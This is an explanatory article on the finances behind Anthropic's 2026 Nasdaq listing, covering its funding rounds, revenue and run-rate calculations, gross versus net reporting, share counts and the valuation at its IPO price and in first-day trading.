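# The revenue multiple and the losses behind Anthropic's expected $2 trillion IPO

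## The expected listing and the figures reported in August 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 19 November 2026 its shares began trading on Nasdaq, a US stock exchange. Three months earlier, several of its investors had expected the listing to value it at $2 trillion or more. A $2 trillion valuation would have been about 43 times the yearly revenue Anthropic had last disclosed. The company had a net loss of nearly $42 billion in 2025. Whether such a price could make sense depends on what each number measures and who produced it.

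Anthropic's product is Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions and write text and software. Businesses are the main customers. Many came for Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits programs, and Anthropic also sells Cowork, a tool for general office work. Anthropic (2026) said in its May funding announcement that customers can also get Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI is stronger among individuals, hundreds of millions of whom use ChatGPT. In *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, Gerut (2026) counts the business customers as an advantage because they switch less readily than individual subscribers and their revenue grows more predictably.

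### Funding rounds, IPOs and the prospectus

Before November, the general public could not buy Anthropic's shares on an exchange. A private company raises money in funding rounds by selling new shares to chosen investors, such as venture capital funds, at a negotiated price. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares, including the new ones, gives the post-money valuation, so called because it includes the cash the company has just received.

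Anthropic announced its Series H, its last big private round before the listing, on 28 May 2026. The round raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so the buyers got roughly 7% of the company, and the price they paid set the value of the rest. The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. Of the money raised, $15 billion came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon, which also sells Anthropic much of its computing power. In February the valuation had been $380 billion, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026).

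News outlets reported two different figures for the May valuation. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* notes that the New York Times put Anthropic at $900 billion and OpenAI at $730 billion, while Bloomberg put them at $965 billion and $852 billion. The differences, $65 billion and $122 billion, equal the amounts the two companies had raised, so the Times was evidently reporting their value before the new money and Bloomberg their value after it.

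An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. The company can sell new shares and keep the proceeds, and existing holders can sell some of theirs in the same offering. Afterwards, anyone with a brokerage account can trade the shares. Fiegerman (2026) writes in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* that companies usually go public to reach the widest possible pool of investors and to let early backers and employees turn their stakes into cash more easily.

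The "size" of an IPO can mean either the money raised or the value of the whole company. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion but initially raised $75 billion. The August forecasts of a record IPO for Anthropic used both meanings. The Financial Times meant the valuation, while Bloomberg's sources, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it* (2026), meant the money raised.

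To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company registers the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, on Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which discloses the company's finances and the risks of owning its shares. A company may first submit a confidential draft, so that SEC staff can review it before customers and competitors read it. Banks then present the company to large investors in a "roadshow", and the company publishes a price range and finally a price. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan led this work for Anthropic.

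In August 2026 Anthropic was still at the confidential stage of its planned listing, so there was no public prospectus. Public information came only from the company's announcements and from what other people had told or shown reporters.

### Revenue, operating result and net result

Revenue is what a company earns from its customers over a period, before costs. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, which for Anthropic are mainly computing power, research and salaries. The net result also includes interest, taxes and gains or losses that have little to do with daily business, such as changes in the value of investments or financing instruments.

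Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was much larger than its operating loss. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic lost $42bn in 2025 as revenue grew 12-fold, Reuters reports*, gives revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, which leaves an operating loss of about $8.06 billion. The net loss was $42 billion, and a single accounting charge of about $34 billion accounted for most of the difference.

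The same kind of item can also increase a company's profit. Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic, and when Anthropic's valuation rises, Amazon's accounts show the increase in the value of its stake. Amazon had net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Gerut notes that the quarter included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside Amazon's operations, primarily from its investments in Anthropic.

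Many companies also publish an "adjusted" operating result, which leaves out certain costs, often the shares they give to employees. Anthropic told investors that its adjusted operating result turned positive in the second quarter of 2026. This is consistent with the previous year's loss because it covers a later period and a different line of the accounts. A positive adjusted operating result does not necessarily mean that the company made a net profit.

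### The $2 trillion expectation

The August figure comes from a Financial Times report by George Hammond, who called it "a dizzying figure", according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Dina (2026) recounted on 13 August, in *Anthropic's $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*, that half a dozen of Anthropic's backers had told the newspaper they expected an October listing at $2 trillion or more. Several investors also said that senior executives had not settled on a target, even in private.

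The backers based their own financial models largely on the company's recent growth, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO*. They expected annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) to reach $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of 2026. One backer thought 30 times revenue would be "the incredibly low end" and arrived at $3 trillion, which requires the $100 billion in revenue that the backers forecast for December. Anthropic's own last figure was $47 billion.

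The Financial Times's sources had good access to the company, but they also owned its shares. A high valuation in the press does existing shareholders no harm and may help raise the price new buyers are willing to pay. The report is therefore decent evidence of what insiders hoped for but much weaker evidence of what the public market would pay.

Bloomberg's reporting is consistent with the account that executives were undecided. Its sources said that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had led recent investor briefings that avoided the question of valuation, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on 21 August. But the company gave investors material they could use to work out a price. Reuters reported in mid-August, in a story carried by Euronext, that the valuation depended on a 2028 revenue forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion. That forecast also became public through unnamed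 sources.

Other outlets soon presented the backers' expectation as the company's plan. Fortune (2026) wrote in its 13 August headline that Anthropic "targets" $2 trillion, although it called the valuation "predicted" in the article's first sentence. By late September, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* that the company was reportedly aiming for more than $2 trillion. Executives may have adopted such a goal by then, but according to the backers they had not done so in August.

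### Where the other August figures came from

Anthropic itself had published the figures from May: the $65 billion funding round, the $965 billion valuation, and a run rate (annualised revenue) above $47 billion. Most of the other figures came from Bloomberg.

*Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) cites documents that Anthropic was showing to prospective investors. They gave preliminary second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion, up from $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million in the second quarter of 2025. Lipschultz and Metz warned that the figures could still change, and Anthropic declined to comment. The New York Times reported $11.6 billion, which is consistent with this. Another figure in circulation in August, $10.9 billion, was Anthropic's own forecast from before the quarter ended, which the company beat.

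Bloomberg first reported the $65 billion run rate on 17 August, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) credits the figure to Bloomberg. Reuters matched the story the same day, citing one person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had given investors the figure in its regular financial updates. The many articles that printed $65 billion therefore rely on Bloomberg's report and one other unnamed person. In July, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a customer, had posted a higher estimate of $74.1 billion from the data firm TickerTrends. The estimate also covered OpenAI's run rate, and neither company confirmed it. If the later reports are right, the Anthropic figure was about $9 billion too high.

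The net loss was the last of the figures to become public. On 21 August, about a week after the $2 trillion report, The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a Bloomberg story based on documents that put the loss at almost $42 billion for 2025, up from about $8.3 billion in 2024. The story gave no cause for the loss but discussed the very high cost of building advanced AI systems, so a reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic had spent $42 billion on computers and staff. The September account of the draft prospectus corrected that impression by reporting that the loss included an accounting charge.

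Unnamed sources supplied both company figures and a shareholder forecast. The quarterly revenue and net loss were Anthropic's own numbers, from documents it had not released. Reuters later found the same net loss in the draft prospectus, which confirmed that figure. The $2 trillion was a forecast by shareholders of what other people would pay, and nobody could check it until there was a price.

### From the filing to the first trade

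Several dates slipped along the way. In August Axios had a source who expected the listing in September or October. The main steps in 2026 were these:

- 1 June: Anthropic submitted a draft Form S-1 to the SEC in confidence. In its short public notice Anthropic stated that it had not yet set the price or the number of shares.
- Early September: Reuters reported that marketing of the shares would begin in mid-October at the earliest, with the listing days before the US midterm elections in November, according to Alliance News' *Anthropic IPO launch shifts towards mid-October*.
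- 28 September: Reuters published its account of the draft prospectus, which was still confidential. It contained the first detailed breakdown of the 2025 loss.
- 26 October: Anthropic filed the document publicly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Nasdaq as the exchange and ANT as the trading symbol, and leaves the price range blank.
- 10 November: Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 a share in the middle of a sell-off in AI stocks. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.3 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, noted that even the top of the range fell well short of $2 trillion.
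- 19 November: trading began, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. That beat SpaceX's $75 billion and made it the largest IPO on record by money raised, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported.

Anthropic listed a month later than its backers had expected. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) cites an Axios estimate that the company listed at about $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the backers' figure. Its value briefly passed $2 trillion when trading opened, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

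## Annual revenue and run rate

Figures for Anthropic's annual revenue that circulated in August 2026 ranged from $4.6 billion to $65 billion. All were roughly correct, but they covered different periods, and only the $4.6 billion was revenue from an actual year.

### Recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is the sales a company may count for a past period under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the accounting rules for US companies. The company counts a sale when it delivers the service, regardless of when the contract is signed or the customer pays. If a customer pays $1,200 on 1 October for a year's subscription to Claude, Anthropic recognises $300 in that calendar year and $900 in the next. When customers pay by usage, Anthropic recognises the revenue as they use the service.

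Anthropic's prospectus and the amendment of 2 November give these totals:

| Period | Recognised revenue | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Claude's first year on sale |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times 2023 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 times 2024 |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | 3.5 times the whole of 2025 |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | 7.2 times the whole of 2025 |

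Subtracting the first quarter's $4.73 billion from the total for the first half of 2026 gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter. Subtracting the half-year total from the nine-month total gives $16.95 billion for the third. Published figures differ slightly because of rounding and early estimates. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, used a press report's figure of $4.8 billion for the first quarter, and Anthropic rounds the third quarter to $17.0 billion on its IPO website.

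Revenue therefore grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the same rates, taken from the amended filing. Over a year, revenue would grow to 4.6 times its starting level at 47% a quarter and to about 36 times at 144%, a rate that no company of this size could keep up for long.

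Revenue had grown at the earlier pace for at least two quarters. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes company valuations on his blog, notes that revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of the first half of 2025. That implies roughly $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $1.4 billion, which leaves about $2 billion of the 2025 total for the fourth quarter. Revenue then more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and again in the second.

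Growth also slowed in dollar terms. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that this was the first time on record that the company added less than in the previous quarter. Year-over-year comparisons are much less sensitive to such a slowdown. Third-quarter revenue was still twelve times that of a year earlier, because the comparison includes all the growth of the preceding winter and spring.

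Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, did not include accounts for the quarter, which had ended 26 days earlier. The company disclosed only that third-quarter revenue was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. Revenue in that earlier quarter was $197 million, so Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, calculated the same day that third-quarter revenue was about $16.9 billion.

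Some readers accused Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thought 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts to the standard of a prospectus, and pointed out that anyone could calculate the results from the document. He also expected the results in the next amendment, where they appeared a week later.

### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

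A run rate is not a GAAP measure, as Smalera points out, and companies define it differently. Most scale up recent revenue, but some use recent bookings, which are signed orders that the company may not have delivered yet.

Anthropic's definition is in the prospectus, and Cape Fear Advisors summarises it. Anthropic treats its two kinds of customer separately:

Run rate = 13 × (usage revenue of the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription revenue)

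Suppose a company charges $10 million for usage over 28 days and collects $2 million a month in subscriptions. Its run rate is $130 million plus $24 million, or $154 million.

The multiplier for usage is 13 because thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly a year. Calendar months would distort the run rate because their lengths vary. At constant daily sales, a 31-day March brings in 11% more than a 28-day February, so multiplying each by 12 would give different run rates for the same business. Every four-week period also has the same number of weekend days, which matters if customers use Claude mainly at work.

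Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews described Anthropic's run-rate formula in late May, before the prospectus was public, citing a person familiar with the matter. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog. OpenAI's method is similar. According to The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for four weeks by 13.

Anthropic has published run rates mainly in announcements about funding and partnerships, several of which Willison (2026) collected. With the later figures, the series runs as follows:

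- End of 2025: about $9 billion.
- 12 February 2026: $14 billion, in the announcement of the Series G funding round.
- Around the end of February: more than $19 billion, according to The Information.
- 6 April: more than $30 billion, in an announcement about computing capacity from Google and the chip company Broadcom.
- May: more than $47 billion, in the Series H announcement.
- Late July: $65 billion, which Bloomberg reported in August.
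- November: $81 billion, from a filing that Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, covered on 11 November.

A run rate does not show whether sales will stay at their recent level. For a growing company, it is also far above the revenue of the past twelve months. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion, while the company had recognised $4.59 billion in revenue over the year. Both figures were accurate, but the run rate reflected December's sales, while the annual revenue included January, when the company was a small fraction of its December size.

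### From $46 billion to $65 billion

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion annualizes to $46 billion. Its late-July run rate was $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. Timing is enough to explain the $19 billion gap, so the gap does not show that Anthropic calculated its run rate generously.

If revenue grows steadily during a quarter, multiplying the quarter's total by four gives roughly the annualised revenue of its middle month. For the second quarter, the result is almost the same as Anthropic's May run rate of $47 billion. Growth of 144% a quarter corresponds to about 35% a month. If revenue grew at that pace throughout, Anthropic took in about $2.8 billion in April, $3.7 billion in May and $5.0 billion in June. June's revenue times twelve would be $60 billion, so reaching a run rate of $65 billion one month later requires only modest further growth.

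Third-quarter revenue is harder to reconcile with the July run rate. The quarter's $16.95 billion averages $5.65 billion a month, only 4% above the $5.4 billion that the run rate implied for July. Three months at July's level would have brought in about $16.25 billion, $0.7 billion less than the quarter's total. If revenue grew steadily from July onward, it grew about 4% a month, compared with 35% in the spring. Counting days instead of months lowers that rate to about 3%, because the quarter had 92 days and the run rate covers 28-day periods.

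Growth may have slowed to a few per cent a month, or the run rate may include something that recognised revenue leaves out. In the second case, July's actual revenue was below $5.4 billion and the rise afterwards was steeper. A large gap between the two measures is unlikely because the run-rate formula starts from actual usage and subscription revenue, but refunds, credits or the treatment of prepaid subscriptions could cause a small one.

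Several run rates fall in or near the first quarter of 2026, so they can be roughly checked against that quarter's revenue. Based on these, the annual pace was about $12 billion in January, $19 billion in February and a little under $30 billion in March. Dividing each by twelve and adding the results gives about $4.9 billion for the quarter, about 4% more than the $4.73 billion Anthropic recognised. Uncertainty over the run rates' dates could account for the whole difference.

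If the July figure was also 4% too high, actual July revenue was $5.2 billion, and revenue grew about 8% a month over the rest of the quarter. That is twice the earlier estimate but still far below 35%. For the spring pace to have continued, July revenue would have had to be about $4.1 billion, a run rate of $49 billion. The reported $65 billion would then have been a third too high, and nothing in the first-quarter figures suggests an error that large.

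Growth therefore most likely slowed, and any difference in definition probably played only a small part. This is an inference from quarterly totals and a handful of run rates, but the recognised revenue figures alone also show a slowdown.

The slowdown probably began before August. The run rate rose 57% between early April and some point in May, then took about twice as long, until late July, to rise another 38%. If the 35% monthly pace had continued from June into July, July's revenue would have been $6.8 billion and the run rate about $81 billion, a level Anthropic did not report until November. The $65 billion figure that appeared in August was already a sign of slower growth compared with a June estimate of $60 billion, but it looked like a surge because most readers compared it with the $47 billion from May.

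The quarterly total doesn't show whether growth was slow and steady through August and September, or whether August was weak and September strong. Mowshowitz mentions claims that usage is seasonally low in the third quarter, which would fit a summer dip. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. Other causes include competition and a shortage of computing power.

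Growth appears to have picked up afterwards, judging by the $81 billion run rate. At 4% a month from July, September's revenue annualises to about $70 billion. If the $81 billion describes October, the run rate rose by roughly 15% in a month, which fits Ehsan's description of a "startling one-month surge". He adds that the same filing contains a warning that growth may slow sharply. One strong month after two months of 4% growth is weak evidence of a new trend. Anthropic's backers forecast $100 billion to $120 billion for the end of 2026, and reaching the bottom of that range from $81 billion requires another 23% growth.

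### Sales through cloud partners

When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, the provider keeps part of the payment. Anthropic can report the sale gross or net, depending on its role in the sale. Gross reporting counts everything the customer paid as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while net reporting counts only what Anthropic receives as revenue.

Take a customer who pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $20. The AI company spends $60 on computing and other costs. (The $20 and $60 are invented for the example.)

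| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud provider's fee | $20 | already deducted |
| Computing and other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Operating profit | $20 | $20 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 20% | 25% |

Gross and net reporting give the same profit in dollars, but gross reporting makes the company look larger and less profitable per dollar of sales. It also makes any valuation look like a smaller multiple of revenue.

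Accounting rules limit a company's choice in how it counts revenue from sales through a cloud provider. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, cites Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig. McKenna says the answer depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. A company that does both is selling its own service and paying the cloud provider to distribute it. A company that does neither is closer to a supplier, whose revenue is what the cloud provider pays it.

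Anthropic reports sales through cloud marketplaces on a gross basis, counting the full price as revenue and the marketplaces' fees as an expense, as Cape Fear Advisors found in the prospectus. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales as revenue. Both methods comply with GAAP, according to Mills.

Whether to count the partners' share of sales made a $20 billion difference to OpenAI's published run rate. In September, Axios and other outlets reported that it had reached $70 billion, but in October it emerged that the figure was $50 billion under OpenAI's usual method. OpenAI had prepared the higher figure for investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic, so it had included the part of partner sales that partners keep. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) described the new figure as lower than the company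 had previously indicated. OpenAI's business had not shrunk, but anyone who took $70 billion as the run rate under the usual method had overstated it by 40%.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualises to $67.8 billion, about a third more than the $50 billion OpenAI reports. But OpenAI's figure is $70 billion when calculated with Anthropic's method, which means the two companies were roughly the same size in September. This comparison is fairer because it uses one method for both. Many articles use OpenAI's own reported figure instead, which overstates Anthropic's lead.

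Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes an earlier accusation, made in an internal OpenAI memo that The Verge obtained, that Anthropic was overstating its revenue metric. Accounting rules allow gross reporting, so "overstating" is too strong a word, but Anthropic's figure would be lower under OpenAI's method by the amount of the fees the cloud companies keep.

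Gross and net revenue can also grow at different rates. If a customer who paid Anthropic $100 directly starts to buy through a cloud provider that keeps $20, gross revenue stays at $100 while net revenue falls to $80. Gross revenue therefore grows faster than net revenue when partners account for a rising share of sales. Net revenue grows faster when customers move from cloud providers to direct contracts.

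### Run rates in an IPO

Damodaran objected to the use of run rates in this IPO shortly before the prospectus appeared. The title of his October post, *From eyeballs to annual run rates*, refers to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors priced internet companies by counting website visitors. He argued that the market would price Anthropic and OpenAI without valuing them. For him, valuing a company means estimating the cash it will produce and the risk that it won't. Pricing it means working out what other buyers will pay, usually from a figure they find exciting. He called such figures "buzzy metrics" and gave the annualised run rate as an example.

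Comparing run rates with website visitors is a little unfair, because a visitor in 1999 might never have paid anything, while Anthropic's run rate is based on money that customers owe for services they have used. But a run rate excludes costs, and it is calculated by projecting the best recent month over a full year.

That is a bold assumption for a company that charges by use. Many people in the industry call the run rate ARR, for annual recurring revenue, a term from software companies whose customers sign subscriptions and mostly renew them. Usage revenue does not recur in the same way, because a customer can use half as much next month without cancelling anything. Willison cites an extreme case from Axios, in which an AI consultant said that one client had spent half a billion dollars in a single month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Multiplied by twelve, that spending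 would add $6 billion to the run rate, about an eighth of the $47 billion that Anthropic had just announced. The story rests on one anonymous consultant and may well be exaggerated, but an unusual month from any large customer would distort the run rate in the same way.

Models that Anthropic released in the six months to the end of September earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, Cape Fear Advisors noted, citing the prospectus. If that pattern continues, most of the next year's sales will have to come from models Anthropic had not yet released when it calculated the run rate.

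Mills makes a more practical objection. Run rates are common in Silicon Valley and suit young companies with a short history, but public-market investors prefer actual revenue, and they need estimates less once a company publishes quarterly accounts.

Still, the run rate was useful in the spring and summer of 2026 because the annual accounts were so out of date. Anthropic's last full-year revenue was $4.59 billion, and by July it was earning more than that every month. Anyone who relied on the annual accounts would have underestimated the company's size by a factor of more than ten. Willison also defended the figures against readers who dismissed them because they came from Anthropic. He argued that the company had given them to investors who were putting in $65 billion, and that lying to those investors would have been securities fraud. Anthropic also knew that a prospectus would soon expose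 any large exaggeration. The accounts have since shown that he was right to trust the figures, as the first-quarter run rates come within about 4% of recognised revenue.

The prospectus made the run rate less necessary, but did not fully replace it. Cape Fear Advisors based its calculations on third-quarter revenue times four, or about $67.8 billion. Anyone can check that figure against the amended filing, and one unusual customer distorts three months of sales less than the four weeks used for a run rate. But a quarterly figure is slower to reflect changes. When trading began on 19 November, the quarter had ended seven weeks earlier, and Anthropic was already reporting a run rate $13 billion above the annualized figure.

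## From share price to company value

A company's stock market value, like a private valuation, is its share price times its number of shares. Anthropic had two share counts in use, and at the top of the November price range they gave values almost $400 billion apart. Working from the same filing, different people valued the company at about $1 trillion, $1.3 trillion and $1.4 trillion.

### The basic share count

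The basic count covers only existing shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) takes this count from the amended prospectus of 10 November, in which Anthropic expected to have 13,086,672,593 shares after the offering. At $70 to $78 each, those shares were worth $916 billion to $1.02 trillion.

Nearly all of these shares are Class A or Class N. Class A shares trade on Nasdaq and carry one vote each. Class N shares have no vote, and their holders are mainly business partners. Both have the same claim on the company's money, so they count equally towards its value. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes three special classes that give voting rights to an independent trust, the founders and the employees. These classes carry no claim on profits, so they affect control of the company but add nothing to its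 value.

The share count rose slightly before the sale closed because Anthropic sold more shares than planned. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives final totals of 7.73 billion Class A and 5.64 billion Class N shares, or 13.37 billion together.

### Options, stock awards and the fully diluted count

The fully diluted count adds securities that could become shares later. Anthropic had three main kinds:

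- An option gives an employee the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*.
- A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met, usually a period of further work.
- A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, or that turns into shares after a certain event.

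Bot Mutiny lists 1.774 billion options, 1.027 billion RSUs and another 47 million RSUs granted after September. Adding them to the 13.09 billion existing shares gives 15.93 billion, worth $1.24 trillion at $78. But most news reports had a higher figure. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, puts the fully diluted value at roughly $1.3 trillion at the midpoint of the range and $1.4 trillion at the top. Dividing by the share price shows how many shares that assumes:

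$1.4 trillion ÷ $78 = 17.9 billion shares

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the bottom of the range at $1.26 trillion. Dividing that by $70 gives 18.0 billion shares, so rounding does not explain the difference. The reported values therefore include about 2 billion potential shares beyond the options and RSUs.

Convertible notes probably account for some of these. MarketWatch reports that agreements restricting sales cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that could come from options, RSUs and convertible notes. About 12.2 billion of these already exist, which leaves 3.3 billion potential shares, about 0.4 billion more than the options and RSUs. About 1.6 billion shares remain unexplained. They may be shares reserved for future staff awards, which some definitions of "fully diluted" include, but this is a guess.

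The basic share count better reflects who owns the company today, and anyone can check it against the prospectus. But it is too low for a long-term investor, because employees who can buy an $83 share for $2.91 will almost certainly do so, and future profits will then be divided among more shares. Someone who bought 1% of Anthropic's existing shares in November would own about 0.73% if every potential share were issued.

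The fully diluted count can be too high because employees who leave early usually lose awards they have not yet earned, and employees who exercise their options pay the company for the shares. Analysts often adjust for these payments by assuming the company uses the money to buy back shares. For Anthropic, this adjustment is small. Staff would pay about $5.2 billion to exercise all their options, enough to buy back 62 million shares at $83 each, or 3.5% of the number issued.

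### The sale

In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic offered 825 million shares, which would have raised $64.4 billion at the top of the price range. Parekh recounts that the banks had received different terms late the evening before, which lasted only a few hours. The terms that replaced them were for a slightly smaller offering at a slightly lower price.

In its amendment of 17 November, Anthropic kept the same offering size and price range of $70 to $78. The next day it sold 980 million shares, 19% more than planned, at $83, 6% above the top of the range (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a third more than the $61 billion the original offer would have raised at its midpoint. Demand within the original price range must have been well above the number of shares on offer. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the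 shares were for individual investors.

Existing holders supplied only 23.6 million of the shares, worth just under $2 billion. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reported, citing a filing, that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold more than $280 million of stock.

The IPO came to $93.5 billion, Anthropic (2026) said when the sale closed on 20 November. The widely reported figure of $81.3 billion leaves out the 147 million additional shares that the underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, bought at $83 each by using their option in full. Anthropic also sold 313 million Class N shares at the same price, for $26.0 billion, in a private placement (a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering). The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. The two sales together raised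 $119.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees.

The private placement is weak evidence that $83 was the right price. The $26 billion total was public on 11 November, a week before the price was set, so these buyers had decided how much to invest and accepted whatever price the IPO produced. Several of them also sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, which gives them a reason to invest that other shareholders lack.

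### The value at each price

Adding the extra IPO shares raises the fully diluted count from 17.9 billion to about 18.2 billion. The two final counts give these values:

| | Share price | Basic value (13.37 billion shares) | Fully diluted value (18.2 billion shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.03 trillion |
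| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.77 trillion |

Press reports match either the basic or the fully diluted column. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives values of about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, $2 trillion at the open and $1.75 trillion at the close, all near the fully diluted values. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) uses the basic value.

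Some reports mixed fully diluted values with values based only on existing shares. Cameron writes that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion and "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close". That would be a fall of more than a third in one afternoon, but the share price fell 13% from its opening level. The $2 trillion is a fully diluted value, while the $1.27 trillion is the closing price times the 13.09 billion existing shares in the 10 November filing.

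At the opening price, Anthropic's value therefore barely reached $2 trillion, and only on the fully diluted count. With the 17.9 billion shares implied by the November range, it would have been $1.996 trillion. On the basic count, the share price would have to be about $150 to value the company at $2 trillion, and the highest price that day was $115. Counting the existing shares plus only the options and RSUs that Bot Mutiny lists gives $1.81 trillion at the open.

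In August, Anthropic's backers expected a value of $2 trillion or more. They probably meant a fully diluted value, because private funding rounds normally use one. For the same reason, the May valuation of $965 billion is best compared with the fully diluted value of $1.51 trillion at the IPO price. The increase is $545 billion, of which about $118 billion is new cash from the IPO and the private placement.

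### Limits on selling

The company's value is calculated by multiplying the price of the latest trade by the total number of shares, including those whose owners are not allowed to sell. The IPO covered 8.4% of Anthropic's existing shares. On the first day, 857 million shares changed hands, according to MarketWatch, though some probably traded more than once. Those trades were worth less than $100 billion at that day's prices, but they set the share price used to value the whole company at $1.3 trillion or $1.77 trillion.

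Most other shares were under lock-up, an agreement by existing holders not to sell for a set time. Lock-ups commonly last about six months and then end all at once. In August Anthropic was considering longer ones, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The final schedule releases shares in stages over about a year, and MarketWatch gives the early ones:

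- 19 November: up to 315 million shares held by staff, former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders.
- 15 December: up to 303 million.
- 5 January 2027: another 303 million.
- 19 January: 353 million.
- 2 February: another 353 million.
- Shortly after the results for 2026: 1.7 billion.

The first release was limited to 10% of that group's holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). By early February, the number of shares people can sell will have risen from 1.127 billion to about 2.75 billion, a fifth of the existing total.

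When few shares are available, the most enthusiastic buyers have a large effect on the price. Holders who think $111.50 is too much cannot sell, and sceptics who want to bet against the stock have few shares to borrow. A first-day price therefore tends to be higher than it would be if all holders could trade freely. MarketWatch expects the later releases to push the price down. That may happen, but the prospectus gave the dates, so buyers could allow for them in advance, and holders who are free to sell may choose not to. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, so their decisions could matter more than those of thousands of employees.

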